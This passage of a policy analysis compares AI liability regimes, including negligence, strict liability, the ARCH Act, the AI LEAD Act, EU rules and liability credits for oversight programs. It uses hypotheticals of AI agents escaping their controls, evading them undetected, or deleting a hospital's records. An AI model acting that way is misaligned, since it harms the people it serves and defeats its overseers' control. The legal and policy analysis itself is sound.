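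Ramakrishnan wants a similar rule for AI models that clearly malfunction. In the milder version, a jury could find the developer negligent based on the malfunction alone. In the stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. This is roughly the reverse of the presumption in Ohio's HB 628, which favors verified developers. The developer's oversight program would then be its main defense, and vague or missing records would hurt the developer more than the victim.

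Ramakrishnan doesn't think lawsuits are enough to make AI safe, partly because fear of being sued can discourage developers from investigating risks. Ramakrishnan argues that government bodies or neutral experts should also check what developers are doing before anyone gets hurt. Lawsuits would remain as a backstop, since regulators may lack expertise or become too close to the industry. A developer could therefore face both outside checks and ordinary negligence claims.

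### Weil's case for strict liability and larger punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, the Touro University critic of SB 3444, thinks negligence law would be too lenient on developers. In a series of articles since 2024, he has argued that courts should treat building and deploying the most advanced AI systems as an *abnormally dangerous activity*. Activities in this legal category, such as blasting, carry strict liability because they remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care.

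Weil's argument starts from how courts usually decide negligence cases, which is to ask what precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model does something dangerous that current science couldn't have predicted or prevented, there may be no such precaution. The victim then loses, even though the developer chose to take the risk and would have kept the profits if things had gone well.

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the remaining risk is too high. Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers in the cases Ramakrishnan reviewed all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. Jurors would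 probably have little sympathy for a company that released a model it couldn't understand or control.

This is a good answer for a developer that ignored a serious risk. It works less well for one that tested thoroughly and had sound reasons to think its model was safe, but was wrong. Under negligence law, that developer's victim gets no compensation. Whether a person prefers negligence or strict liability depends largely on whether they find that acceptable.

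Strict liability still can't make a developer pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. No insurer would fully cover such a disaster either. Weil proposes charging developers for this uninsurable risk when a smaller accident reveals it, through punitive damages that wouldn't require proof of malice or recklessness.

Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 million, but no court could collect $10 trillion afterward. Suppose the release also creates a 1 in 50 chance of a smaller accident with the same underlying cause, such as an agent escaping its controls and destroying a hospital's records. If the developer owed $5 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, its expected payment would be $100 million, the same as the expected loss from the catastrophe.

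Under this formula, an oversight program could save a developer a lot of money, but only if it made a catastrophe less likely. If better controls reduced the chance of a catastrophe to 1 in a million and the chance of the smaller accident stayed the same, the punitive damages would fall to $500 million. A program that was documented but not carried out would not reduce the damages, as long as the court could tell.

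That is a lot to ask of a court, because experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe and a jury would have to choose a number. Punitive damages also normally require outrageous conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the hospital lost $10 million, a $5 billion award would be 500 times the compensation. The proposal makes economic sense, but it would need a large change in the law.

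### The ARCH Act

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that states could adopt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would impose strict liability for any of these harms:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people
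- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of anything else whose disruption would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, health or safety
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

The deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. Property damage can also add up over 12 months. These are almost the same thresholds at which SB 3444 would have let developers *escape* liability for negligence.

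The model bill declares the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity. Courts probably would not do so on their own. They have generally refused to apply the category to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to people who use them. The Restatement also excludes activities in common use, and more companies will soon be able to build highly capable models.

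One of the bill's findings is that people who carry on such activities are liable regardless of fault, defect or "compliance with industry practice." Findings explain a law's purpose and don't create duties, but the binding sections have the same effect. A developer is liable without regard to negligence, recklessness or intent, even if it tested its models, published a framework or passed an audit. It also can't argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. California already bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

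If several developers contributed to a model, each could owe victims the full amount. The developers could then divide that amount among themselves according to how much each contributed to the harm. Even then, a developer with an excellent oversight program would get no discount compared with a careless one. The act exempts businesses that only used the model, such as hospitals, but they could still face claims under other laws.

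A program might matter only to the size of civil penalties. The state attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, or more for damage to critical infrastructure, and a judge could presumably consider how careful the developer had been when setting the amount. This would be consistent with the corporate-law approach.

The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers harms below the thresholds and treats developers very differently. Following a regulation, voluntary standard or industry practice wouldn't by itself defeat a claim, but courts would have to consider the developer's testing, monitoring and security when deciding whether a model was defective. They would also ask whether people could realistically have used the model's controls to prevent the harm, so an emergency stop that nobody could reach in time wouldn't protect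 the developer from liability. Developers would have to keep records for at least six years, and a court could hold any missing records against them.

### Bills in Congress

US Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*) in September 2025. The bill would create a federal right to sue the developer of an AI system for careless design, inadequate warnings, breaking an express promise about the system, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for such a defect would be strict, applying even if the developer had "exercised all possible care."

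This is less strict than it sounds because, as in existing product liability law, a victim who blamed the design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk. It might be hard to show that a differently trained model would have behaved better. But the bill lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, so some victims could win without identifying the flaw.

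The AI LEAD Act contains no defense based on compliance. A system that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation would automatically be defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. If a system complied, a court could take that into account but still find the system defective. Both provisions come almost directly from the Restatement on product liability. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary, the act would cover any lawsuit filed after it became law, even one about an earlier harm.

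Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft, the Trump America AI Act, would give developers a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move toward product liability. The Federal Trade Commission could write rules to enforce the duty. Evidence about an oversight program would be relevant to whether a developer had met it, much as in an ordinary negligence case.

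In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Trahan had already worked with Representative Jay Obernolte on the draft that would require large developers to hire outside verifiers. The two drafts suggest that a legislator can support verification without offering protection from lawsuits in return. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework on catastrophic AI risks the same day.

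Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have a narrower bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Such a law could fill the gap that Hugging Face might face under negligence law.

Some members of the Trump administration now favor liability too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Their position is in some tension with the White House's March recommendation that states not penalize developers for other people's misuse of their models. It also relies on largely untested laws. Legal experts told Eastland that few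 precedents establish who must pay for damage by a rogue agent, or how careful a developer has to be.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU has adopted a form of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defective product, meaning one that lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

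The directive protects only individuals. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and damage to data that they don't use for work at all. A hospital that lost its records couldn't use the directive, and neither could the dentist whose bookkeeping agent deleted the practice's files. They would need a contract claim or a claim under national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove claims based on fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

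A victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them. But a court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

1. The manufacturer refused to disclose relevant evidence after a court ordered it to.
2. The product broke a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.
3. The product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

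The court can also presume a defect, or the causal link, if the technology's complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. The third presumption is very similar to the rule Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law, except that a European developer would have to show that its product wasn't defective, rather than that it had been careful.

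The second presumption might arise if a developer violated the EU AI Act, although courts will have to decide which of the act's duties count as product safety rules. Breaking a voluntary promise wouldn't be enough to trigger it.

Two of a manufacturer's defenses are important for oversight programs. One applies if the defect resulted from following a legal requirement. The requirement itself must have caused the defect, so obeying the law isn't enough. A developer that met every duty in the AI Act and still released a dangerous chatbot couldn't use this defense.

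The other is the *development risk* defense, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is what anyone, not just the developer, could have discovered, so a developer can't benefit from skipping a test that would have revealed the problem. This defense is the closest the directive comes to rewarding a good oversight program, because extensive test records could help prove that a defect was undiscoverable. For software, the relevant period includes the time after release when the manufacturer still controls the product, for instance through updates. Individual countries can restrict the defense.

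The table compares two accidents in which the developer took reasonable care and can prove it. The first destroys $10 million worth of a hospital's records, and the second kills 150 people.

| Rule | The hospital's claim | The families' claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Fails | Fail |
| Ramakrishnan's stronger malfunction rule | Fails | Fail |
| AI LEAD Act | Succeeds if the system was defective | Succeed if the system was defective |
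| ARCH Act | Not covered, unless the accident significantly disrupted critical infrastructure | Succeed |
| EU directive | Not covered | Succeed if the system was defective and no defense applies |

### Lost benefits and uncertain causes

The main economic argument against strict liability is that developers would have to pay for all the harm their models cause but could collect only some of the benefits. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. A good answer may prevent an overdose, but the developer earns almost nothing from it. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer to hurt themselves, it would have good reason to train the model to refuse such questions. Under negligence law, it would pay only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

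Weil replies that governments should subsidize AI that benefits the public and let strict liability deal with the harm. But as Ramakrishnan points out, a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's decision about the medicine question. To change it, the government would have to reward particular helpful answers, which seems impossible to administer.

Some supporters of strict liability would accept losing an activity that can't pay for the harm it causes. In an 1880 case about a steam engine whose sparks had burned a haystack, an English judge wrote that if the machine's profits couldn't cover the damage, it "ought to be suppressed." The history of vaccines is a warning against applying this view too broadly. Several manufacturers left the American market in the 1980s because of lawsuits, although vaccines were saving many more people than they harmed.

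The objection is weaker against a law limited to catastrophes, since one answer about medicine won't kill 100 people. But the ARCH Act counts deaths over a year and across all of a developer's models. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might contribute to 100 separate deaths while preventing thousands. Limiting the act to single events, or to related failures, would avoid most of this problem.

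Strict liability also wouldn't solve every problem with proving causation. In a negligence case, the victim must show that both the model and the developer's carelessness caused the harm. If the developer skipped a test, for instance, the victim must show that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have delayed the release. Strict liability removes the need to prove that carelessness caused the harm, but the victim must still prove that the model did. If hackers attack a power company using a model whose weights anyone can download, the developer has no logs of what they did, and the power company may never learn which model they used.

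Courts have sometimes made causation easier to prove. Some women developed cancer from the drug DES, which their mothers had taken, but couldn't identify the company that made it. California's supreme court let them sue several manufacturers and divided the damages by market share. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a Navy hospital gave her double the maximum dose of a drug. A federal appeals court accepted that the overdose had caused the disease, partly because doses are limited to prevent such harm.

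But judges more readily find causation when the defendant was clearly careless. Ramakrishnan expects this to continue, perhaps unofficially, even if legislators adopt strict liability. The quality of a developer's oversight program could therefore influence a strict liability case, even though it is supposed to be irrelevant there.

### Insurance, caps and compensation funds

A developer can't pay more than it has, which leaves victims short of money and can also weaken its incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. The ARCH Act has no cap, compensation fund or insurance requirement, so after a trillion-dollar disaster the victims might win in court but only share what was left of a bankrupt company. The AI LEAD Act would let victims seek compensation from the business that used the system if the developer was insolvent. That could help victims, but it might also bankrupt a business that had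 done nothing wrong, such as a hospital.

Weil would require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Insurers could charge lower premiums to developers with good oversight programs. This would reward oversight, and the developers would still owe victims full compensation. The reward would also come before an accident, while there was still time to prevent it.

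Getting insurers to offer the coverage would be difficult. They price most risks from past claims, and there are few for frontier AI. A general-purpose model can also go wrong, or help someone do wrong, in far more ways than a self-driving car. In late 2025 several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Requiring coverage that no developer could get would amount to a ban, so legislators would probably have to start by requiring a modest amount and raise it as the market grew.

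A cap on liability would make the risk easier to insure. Kierans and colleagues think a cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act could persuade AI developers to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. But the cap in that act covers nuclear operators who are required to have a government license, not ones who volunteered for stricter standards. After the most serious accidents, they also have to give up many of their usual legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

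A similar system for AI would impose strict liability up to a high limit, unlike the immunity in SB 3444. The nuclear industry's insurance and shared pool total about $16 billion, with more than 90 reactors contributing. If only five AI developers supported a fund of that size, each would owe about $3.2 billion. The largest could probably afford this, but a smaller company might be kept out of the market.

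A compensation fund could pay victims faster, without a trial about who was careless. A small tax on each dose has financed the American program for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, and victims must generally apply to it before suing a manufacturer. AI developers could pay into a similar fund according to how widely people used their models and how dangerous the models were.

A fund would still have to decide whether an AI system had caused each injury, which is often harder than deciding whether a vaccine did. Ramakrishnan also questions why a government scheme should help someone injured by an AI system but not someone with the same injury from another cause. A fund has a clear advantage in a large disaster, though, because it could pay the victims first and recover what it could from the developer later. A dispute about the quality of the oversight program wouldn't delay their compensation.

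The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends studying combinations of liability approaches for autonomous AI. One plausible combination would use negligence for everyday harms, strict liability up to an insured limit for catastrophes, and a public fund for losses above that limit. A developer's good oversight program wouldn't deprive victims of compensation, but it could still lower the developer's premiums and penalties.

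## How a liability credit changes a developer's incentives

Much of the appeal of strict liability is that a developer required to pay for all the harm its systems cause would seem to have a strong incentive to prevent it. A liability credit would seem only to weaken that incentive. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports that strict liability is winning support but might not work and could hold back open-source AI.

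Supporters of credits argue that full liability can discourage a company from looking for problems. Opponents expect that a credit would lead companies to produce more documents without taking more care. Both effects are possible, and simple arithmetic shows when each is likely to be larger.

### Why full liability can discourage monitoring

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) analyzes companies that must pay for their employees' crimes however hard they tried to prevent them. Monitoring lowers such a company's legal costs by deterring some crimes, but raises them by uncovering some of the crimes that still happen. If the second effect is larger, monitoring costs the company money even if the monitoring itself is free.

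*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) gives an example in which monitoring reduces crime but raises the fines a company can expect to pay. If the company doesn't monitor its staff, five employees break the law and the government detects one crime in five. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. If the fine is $10 million for each crime detected, the company can expect to pay $10 million without monitoring and $15 million with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. Raising the fine to $100 million per crime widens the gap, because the company can then expect to pay $100 million without monitoring and $150 million with it.

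This problem arises only when harm might otherwise stay hidden or be impossible to trace to the developer. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, the hospital will notice whether or not the developer reads its logs. But if criminals use a model to steal the records, the logs may be the only evidence of which model they used. Arlen's argument is therefore weak for visible, traceable disasters, and much stronger for misuse and for agents that evade their controls without doing obvious damage.

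Even without a credit, full liability can produce paper compliance. Suppose the company announces that it will monitor its staff, and they believe it, so only three break the law. If the company then secretly skips the monitoring, the government still detects only one crime in five, and the company expects to pay $6 million instead of $15 million. Employees who work this out will ignore the announcement. Arlen and Kraakman call this a credibility problem, and it gives courts a reason to check afterward whether a company did what it promised.

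Full liability works better than a credit for precautions that make harm less likely without making it easier to detect. For an AI developer, these might include limiting an agent's credentials or locking down a model's weights. The developer knows better than a court which of these precautions are worth the money, and it will want to choose the right ones if it expects to pay for the harm. The case for a credit is strongest for monitoring, investigating and reporting.

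### Arlen and Kraakman's solution

Arlen and Kraakman recommend a high penalty for companies that don't monitor, investigate and report, and a lower one for companies that do. The lower penalty still has to be large enough that the company pays, on average, for the harm it causes. In their example, each crime does $10 million of harm and the government detects half the crimes at a company that monitors. The lower penalty should therefore be $20 million, which averages $10 million per crime.

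Monitoring saves a company money only if the higher penalty is more than $33 million. A company that monitors expects to pay $30 million for its three crimes, plus $3 million for the monitoring. A company that doesn't monitor commits five crimes and pays the higher penalty for the one the government detects. Reporting is then cheaper too. If the government has an 80 percent chance of finding a crime that the company has already found, keeping quiet costs more than $26.4 million on average, compared with $20 million for reporting it.

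In this scheme, even the reduced penalty is twice the harm. The credit spares a careful company an extra charge, but the company still pays, on average, for all the harm its employees do. This is very different from the immunity in Illinois SB 3444 and from federal sentencing. Arlen and Kraakman thought the federal fines for companies with full credit were too low to make up for undetected crimes, even after adding repayment to victims.

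They also argued that the discount for reporting should depend on the chance of getting caught. Halving a fine persuades a company to report only if it thinks the government has at least a 50 percent chance of finding out anyway. If regulators would discover only one hidden AI incident in ten, the discount would have to be 90 percent.

They also object to the federal rule that normally denies credit when a senior executive took part in the crime, because it gives a company too little reason to monitor its executives. This objection has some force for AI developers, where the people who most need monitoring may be those who approve releases. A reasonable compromise might be to treat executives like less senior managers, whose involvement only creates a presumption against the company.

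This would be hard for judges, who would have to estimate how likely detection was with and without a good program. Arlen and Kraakman reply that a judge only has to decide whether some further precaution would have prevented more harm than it cost, not design the ideal program. They also suggest separate credits for monitoring and reporting in many cases, so that a company that fears losing the reporting credit over a late report still has a reason to monitor.

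### When a paper program is cheaper

An invented example shows how much the accuracy of those judgments matters. Suppose an AI system has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm if its developer has no oversight program. A paper program costs $1 million and doesn't change that chance, while a real program costs $6 million and cuts it to 1 percent. The developer wants the lowest expected cost, which is the cost of the program plus the chance of the harm multiplied by what the developer would pay if it happened.

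| Rule | No program | Paper program | Real program | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $20 million | $21 million | $16 million | Real |
| Publishing documents removes all liability | $20 million | $1 million | $6 million | Paper |
| Full liability, but the developer has only $400 million | $8 million | $9 million | $10 million | None |
| The same developer, with a 60% credit that goes to 90% of real programs and 10% of paper ones | $8 million | $8.52 million | $7.84 million | Real |
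| The same, but 50% of paper programs get the credit | $8 million | $6.60 million | $7.84 million | Paper |

Under full liability, having no program costs the developer 2 percent of $1 billion, or $20 million. A paper program adds $1 million, for a total of $21 million. A real program costs $6 million plus 1 percent of $1 billion, or $16 million, so the developer chooses it even without a credit.

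If publishing documents removes all liability, the developer pays only for its oversight program, and a program that exists only on paper costs $5 million less than a working one. Any liability discount of more than 50 percent also makes the paper program the cheapest choice, if every developer with the right documents gets it.

Now suppose the developer has only $400 million. It can't lose more than that, so having no program costs 2 percent of $400 million, or $8 million. A real program costs $6 million plus 1 percent of $400 million, or $10 million. The program would still prevent $10 million of expected harm for $6 million, but most of the benefit would go to victims the developer could never have paid in full. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that a company ignores any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies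 this to AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money. The largest AI developers could easily pay a $1 billion judgment, but a disaster that cost trillions would create the same incentive problem for them.

A credit can help here only if it reduces what the developer actually pays. Taking 60 percent off a $1 billion judgment leaves $400 million, which is everything the developer has, so the developer gains nothing. If the credit instead takes 60 percent off the $400 million, and developers with real programs receive it 90 percent of the time, their average payment after an accident is 46 percent of $400 million, or $184 million. With a 1 percent chance of an accident, the expected payment is $1.84 million. Adding the $6 million program brings the total to $7.84 million, slightly less than the $8 million cost of having no program.

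The real program also has to cost the developer less than a paper one. A paper program costs $9 million if it never gets the credit. Each 10 percentage points of chance that it does lowers its expected cost by $480,000, so at about 24 percent it matches the real program's $7.84 million. Above that, the paper program is cheaper. If fewer than about 83 percent of real programs got the credit, the developer would do better with no program at all. Legislators can therefore tell little about a credit's value from its size unless they also know how accurately someone can check the programs.

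Under ordinary negligence law, by comparison, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. Shavell found that this gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. In the example, if courts cleared 90 percent of real programs, a real program would cost $6.4 million and would remain the cheapest choice as long as courts cleared fewer than about 33 percent of paper ones. The 60 percent credit therefore encourages care less than negligence law does in this case, although victims of a careful developer would receive more under the credit.

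### Who pays for the incentive

The 60 percent credit in the example cuts what victims collect from $400 million to $160 million, on losses of $1 billion. A credit that reduced only penalties wouldn't hurt them, but it also wouldn't influence this developer, because compensation would use up everything it had before it paid any fine.

Regulators could avoid this by checking programs before an accident, which Arlen and Kraakman suggest for companies that couldn't afford the penalties afterward. The developer with $400 million saves $2 million by having no program instead of a real one. An expected fine of more than $2 million for lacking a real program would cancel that saving without reducing what victims receive. If inspectors caught only half the offenders, the fine would have to exceed $4 million. Both figures are above the current state maximum for a first violation.

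Another possibility is to require developers to carry insurance. An insurer covering the full $1 billion might charge $20 million to a developer with a paper program or none, and $10 million to one with a real program. The developer's total costs would then be the same as under full liability, and a real program would be the cheapest option. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such a requirement can weaken the incentive to reduce risk if insurers can't observe how careful their customers are. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, having no program would be cheapest. Insurers would therefore still have to tell real programs from paper ones, but they would have a reason to do it well because they lose money when they get it wrong.

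The example assumes that the harm is always discovered and traced to the developer, so Arlen's problem never arises. It leaves out legal fees, damage to the company's reputation, and smaller accidents that a real program might also prevent. A real program could also delay the launch, which may cost more than the $6 million. Finally, the example assumes that a real program halves the risk, but studies of corporate compliance suggest that the effects of actual programs vary widely.

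The example also leaves out customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider that sells access to other businesses by the token (a small chunk of text). In the model, making the provider liable for accidents raises its fees but doesn't change anyone's safety investment or profits, because the provider passes the cost on. This result may be too pessimistic for a competitive market, where a safer developer would have less cost to pass on and could charge less than its rivals. But it is a reason to doubt that changing liability always changes behavior.

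### When a warning becomes evidence

A real oversight program also depends on people writing down bad news. Suppose an engineer finds that an agent sometimes deletes files after a command fails. Describing the problem plainly in a memo helps colleagues fix it. If nobody fixes it and the agent later wipes a hospital's records, the hospital can also use the memo to help prove that the developer knew. A vague memo about "remaining edge cases" would be less useful to both the colleagues and the hospital.

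In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue that the AI companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they could foresee the harm. They expect company lawyers to push for less candor, and call this "the rational legal move."

Something similar has happened in cybersecurity. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) studied the lawyers who coordinate companies' responses to cyberattacks, partly to keep the findings confidential. FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes their finding that lawyers tried to prevent risk assessments that showed "significant or glaring vulnerabilities." According to Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity*, one law firm's blog suggested that companies separate the recommendations from the findings in investigative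 reports, or consider having no such reports.

The study relied on interviews, so it is good evidence of what lawyers advise but can't show how many attacks better records would have prevented. AI developers may also find it harder to stop writing things down, since their engineers need detailed test results to improve the next model. Still, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says there is no reason to think AI will avoid the problem.

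There is some legal pressure in the other direction. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises companies that use autonomous systems to document their risk controls, because jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. A company with no records would have little to show them. VandeHei and Allen expect developers' lawyers to argue that the companies spoke often about the dangers and worked to reduce them.

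Written warnings help a developer in court only if somebody acted on them, so a cautious lawyer would advise staff to record problems only after solving them. Colleagues who could have helped would then learn of the problems too late. A liability credit could reinforce this habit if judges rewarded records that showed no problems. Judges could instead ask the developer for examples of serious problems its program found and what managers did about them. A program that had supposedly run for years without finding any would look suspicious.

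### Secret audits and compulsory reports

Legislators could protect candor more directly with a *privilege*, a rule that keeps certain documents out of court. By the end of 1996 at least 18 states had one for companies' internal environmental audits. Typically, a company that found a violation had to report and fix it promptly to keep the protection.

In theory, a privilege can solve Arlen's problem. In the example with the $10 million fine, it would keep the chance of detection at one in five even if the company monitored its staff. The company would then expect to pay $6 million in fines for three crimes and $3 million for monitoring, a total of $9 million, compared with $10 million without monitoring.

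But Arlen and Kraakman think a privilege is generally worse than a well-designed credit, because it removes one reason not to monitor without giving the company a positive reason to do so. Once employees believe the company is monitoring them, it can still save the $3 million by not monitoring. Prosecutors also can't use the audit against the employees who broke the law. And because fewer crimes come to light, the fine for each detected crime would need to be $50 million to make the company pay for the full $10 million of harm per crime. Under Arlen and Kraakman's scheme, a company that monitors would pay $20 million. Some companies couldn't afford the $50 million fine.

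A legal privilege that let developers keep their oversight programs' results secret would harm victims even more in AI cases. A hospital suing a developer for negligence needs the developer's test results and internal warnings, which the privilege could hide. A court also couldn't check whether a program was real without seeing what it had found. A developer that claims a credit for its program should at least have to give up any right to keep the results secret.

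Mandatory reporting doesn't keep incidents secret, but it needs a large penalty for failing to report. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that will cost it $20 million if it becomes known, and the fine for not reporting it is $1 million. Reporting costs $20 million, while getting caught after keeping quiet costs $21 million. Reporting is therefore less expensive on average only if the chance of getting caught is above about 95 percent.

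Halving the $20 million liability for developers that report would lower that figure to about 48 percent. Raising the fine for not reporting to $20 million would lower it to 50 percent, which is almost as good. If the liability is compensation, the higher fine is clearly better, because the victims still get the full amount.

A duty to report covers only problems the developer has found, so by itself it can discourage developers from looking for them. That is a reason to combine it with required monitoring or outside audits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* favors disclosure requirements along with voluntary, anonymous reports to a government database, and warns against giving developers blanket immunity in return for certification.

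*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbor for developers that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it. They could get reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. Rewarding these steps is much better than rewarding a published plan, because the developer has to find a violation and act on it. Reduced penalties fit Arlen and Kraakman's analysis better than immunity does, because a developer with full immunity would have good reason to report its failures but less reason to spend money preventing them.

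## What studies show about paper programs and working programs

A liability credit makes sense only if oversight programs prevent harm in practice. Researchers have measured their effects since the 1980s, mostly in fields such as pollution, workplace safety and job discrimination. The results range from large improvements to signs that a program made matters worse.

Most of this research has the same weaknesses. Companies choose whether to have a program, and those that have just been in trouble with regulators may be especially likely to start one. Researchers also tend to see only detected violations. If a new program uncovers ten violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, the company's record looks worse even though the program is working.

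### Programs that look right on paper

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), law professor Kimberly Krawiec, the best-known skeptic, argues that companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good program, such as a code of conduct and a training course, and that courts have trouble judging years later whether the program worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore gain legal protection without changing its behavior. Honest companies also have to pay for extra procedures in case an employee breaks the law anyway. Krawiec accepts that most managers probably want to prevent violations.

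The sociologist Lauren Edelman's research explains why companies without bad intentions might end up with a paper program. American civil rights laws didn't specify what an employer had to do to comply, so personnel managers and lawyers came up with visible responses, such as equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures. In a 1992 study of 346 organizations, Edelman traced how these *symbolic structures* spread among employers until having them came to stand for obeying the law. Judges later began accepting them too. The research doesn't measure how many of the structures failed.

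Krawiec looked for evidence that programs work and found little. Studies of ethics codes had mixed results, and many relied on hypothetical dilemmas or on asking people whether they thought codes were important. In one of the more careful studies, Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. Almost none could name a time when their company's code had changed what they did, and some had never looked at it.

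Only three large studies had tested programs like those in the federal Sentencing Guidelines, and none found that they prevented violations. In the earliest, M. Cash Mathews examined the actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980, and found little connection between those actions and the companies' codes or how the companies enforced them. Companies whose codes mentioned protecting the corporation's reputation tended to have more violations.

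Marie McKendall, Beverly DeMarr and Catherine Jones-Rikkers carried out the closest test in 2002. They compared companies' compliance programs with their violations of workplace safety law over time, covering every element in the guidelines except having a particular person in charge. Krawiec reports that the programs made no difference to violations overall. Companies with more of the recommended elements had more willful and repeat violations, which managers are especially likely to know about. McKendall and colleagues suspected that some companies used their programs to hide managers' involvement or reduce liability.

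That is possible, but a company with a bad safety record also has more reason to build a large program. Financial pressure may matter more than either explanation. In the same study, companies with falling profits had more violations. McKendall and Wagner's *Motive, Opportunity, Choice, and Corporate Illegality* (1997), an earlier study of 80 American industrial companies, linked low profits across an industry to more serious environmental violations. A program that works in a good year might fail when managers are under heavy pressure to cut costs.

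Three studies are weak evidence that programs never work, and Krawiec doesn't claim this. The law professor Frank Bowman also complained about the shortage of evidence in *Drifting Down the Dnieper with Prince Potemkin*. American companies spent heavily on compliance after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but Maurice Stucke was still asking in *In Search of Effective Ethics and Compliance Programs* (2014) why the promise of lower penalties hadn't eliminated ineffective programs.

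Ethics codes look somewhat better in surveys of employees. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* surveyed 613 American management accountants. Those whose companies had ethics codes saw less wrongdoing at work but were no more willing to report what they saw. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, described the research on codes as mixed and noted that some critics think they can even encourage crime.

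### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the American chemical industry started Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Every member of the main trade association had to sign up, but the association didn't penalize members that ignored the codes.

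In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared toxic emissions from members' and nonmembers' plants, using data on more than 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996 and adjusting for size and type of production. Members' plants started out dirtier and improved more slowly than nonmembers' plants. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

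Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why companies are tempted to free-ride. When one company fails to regulate itself, the consequences often fall on the whole industry, so a polluter can benefit from the program's reputation while its competitors pay for the improvements.

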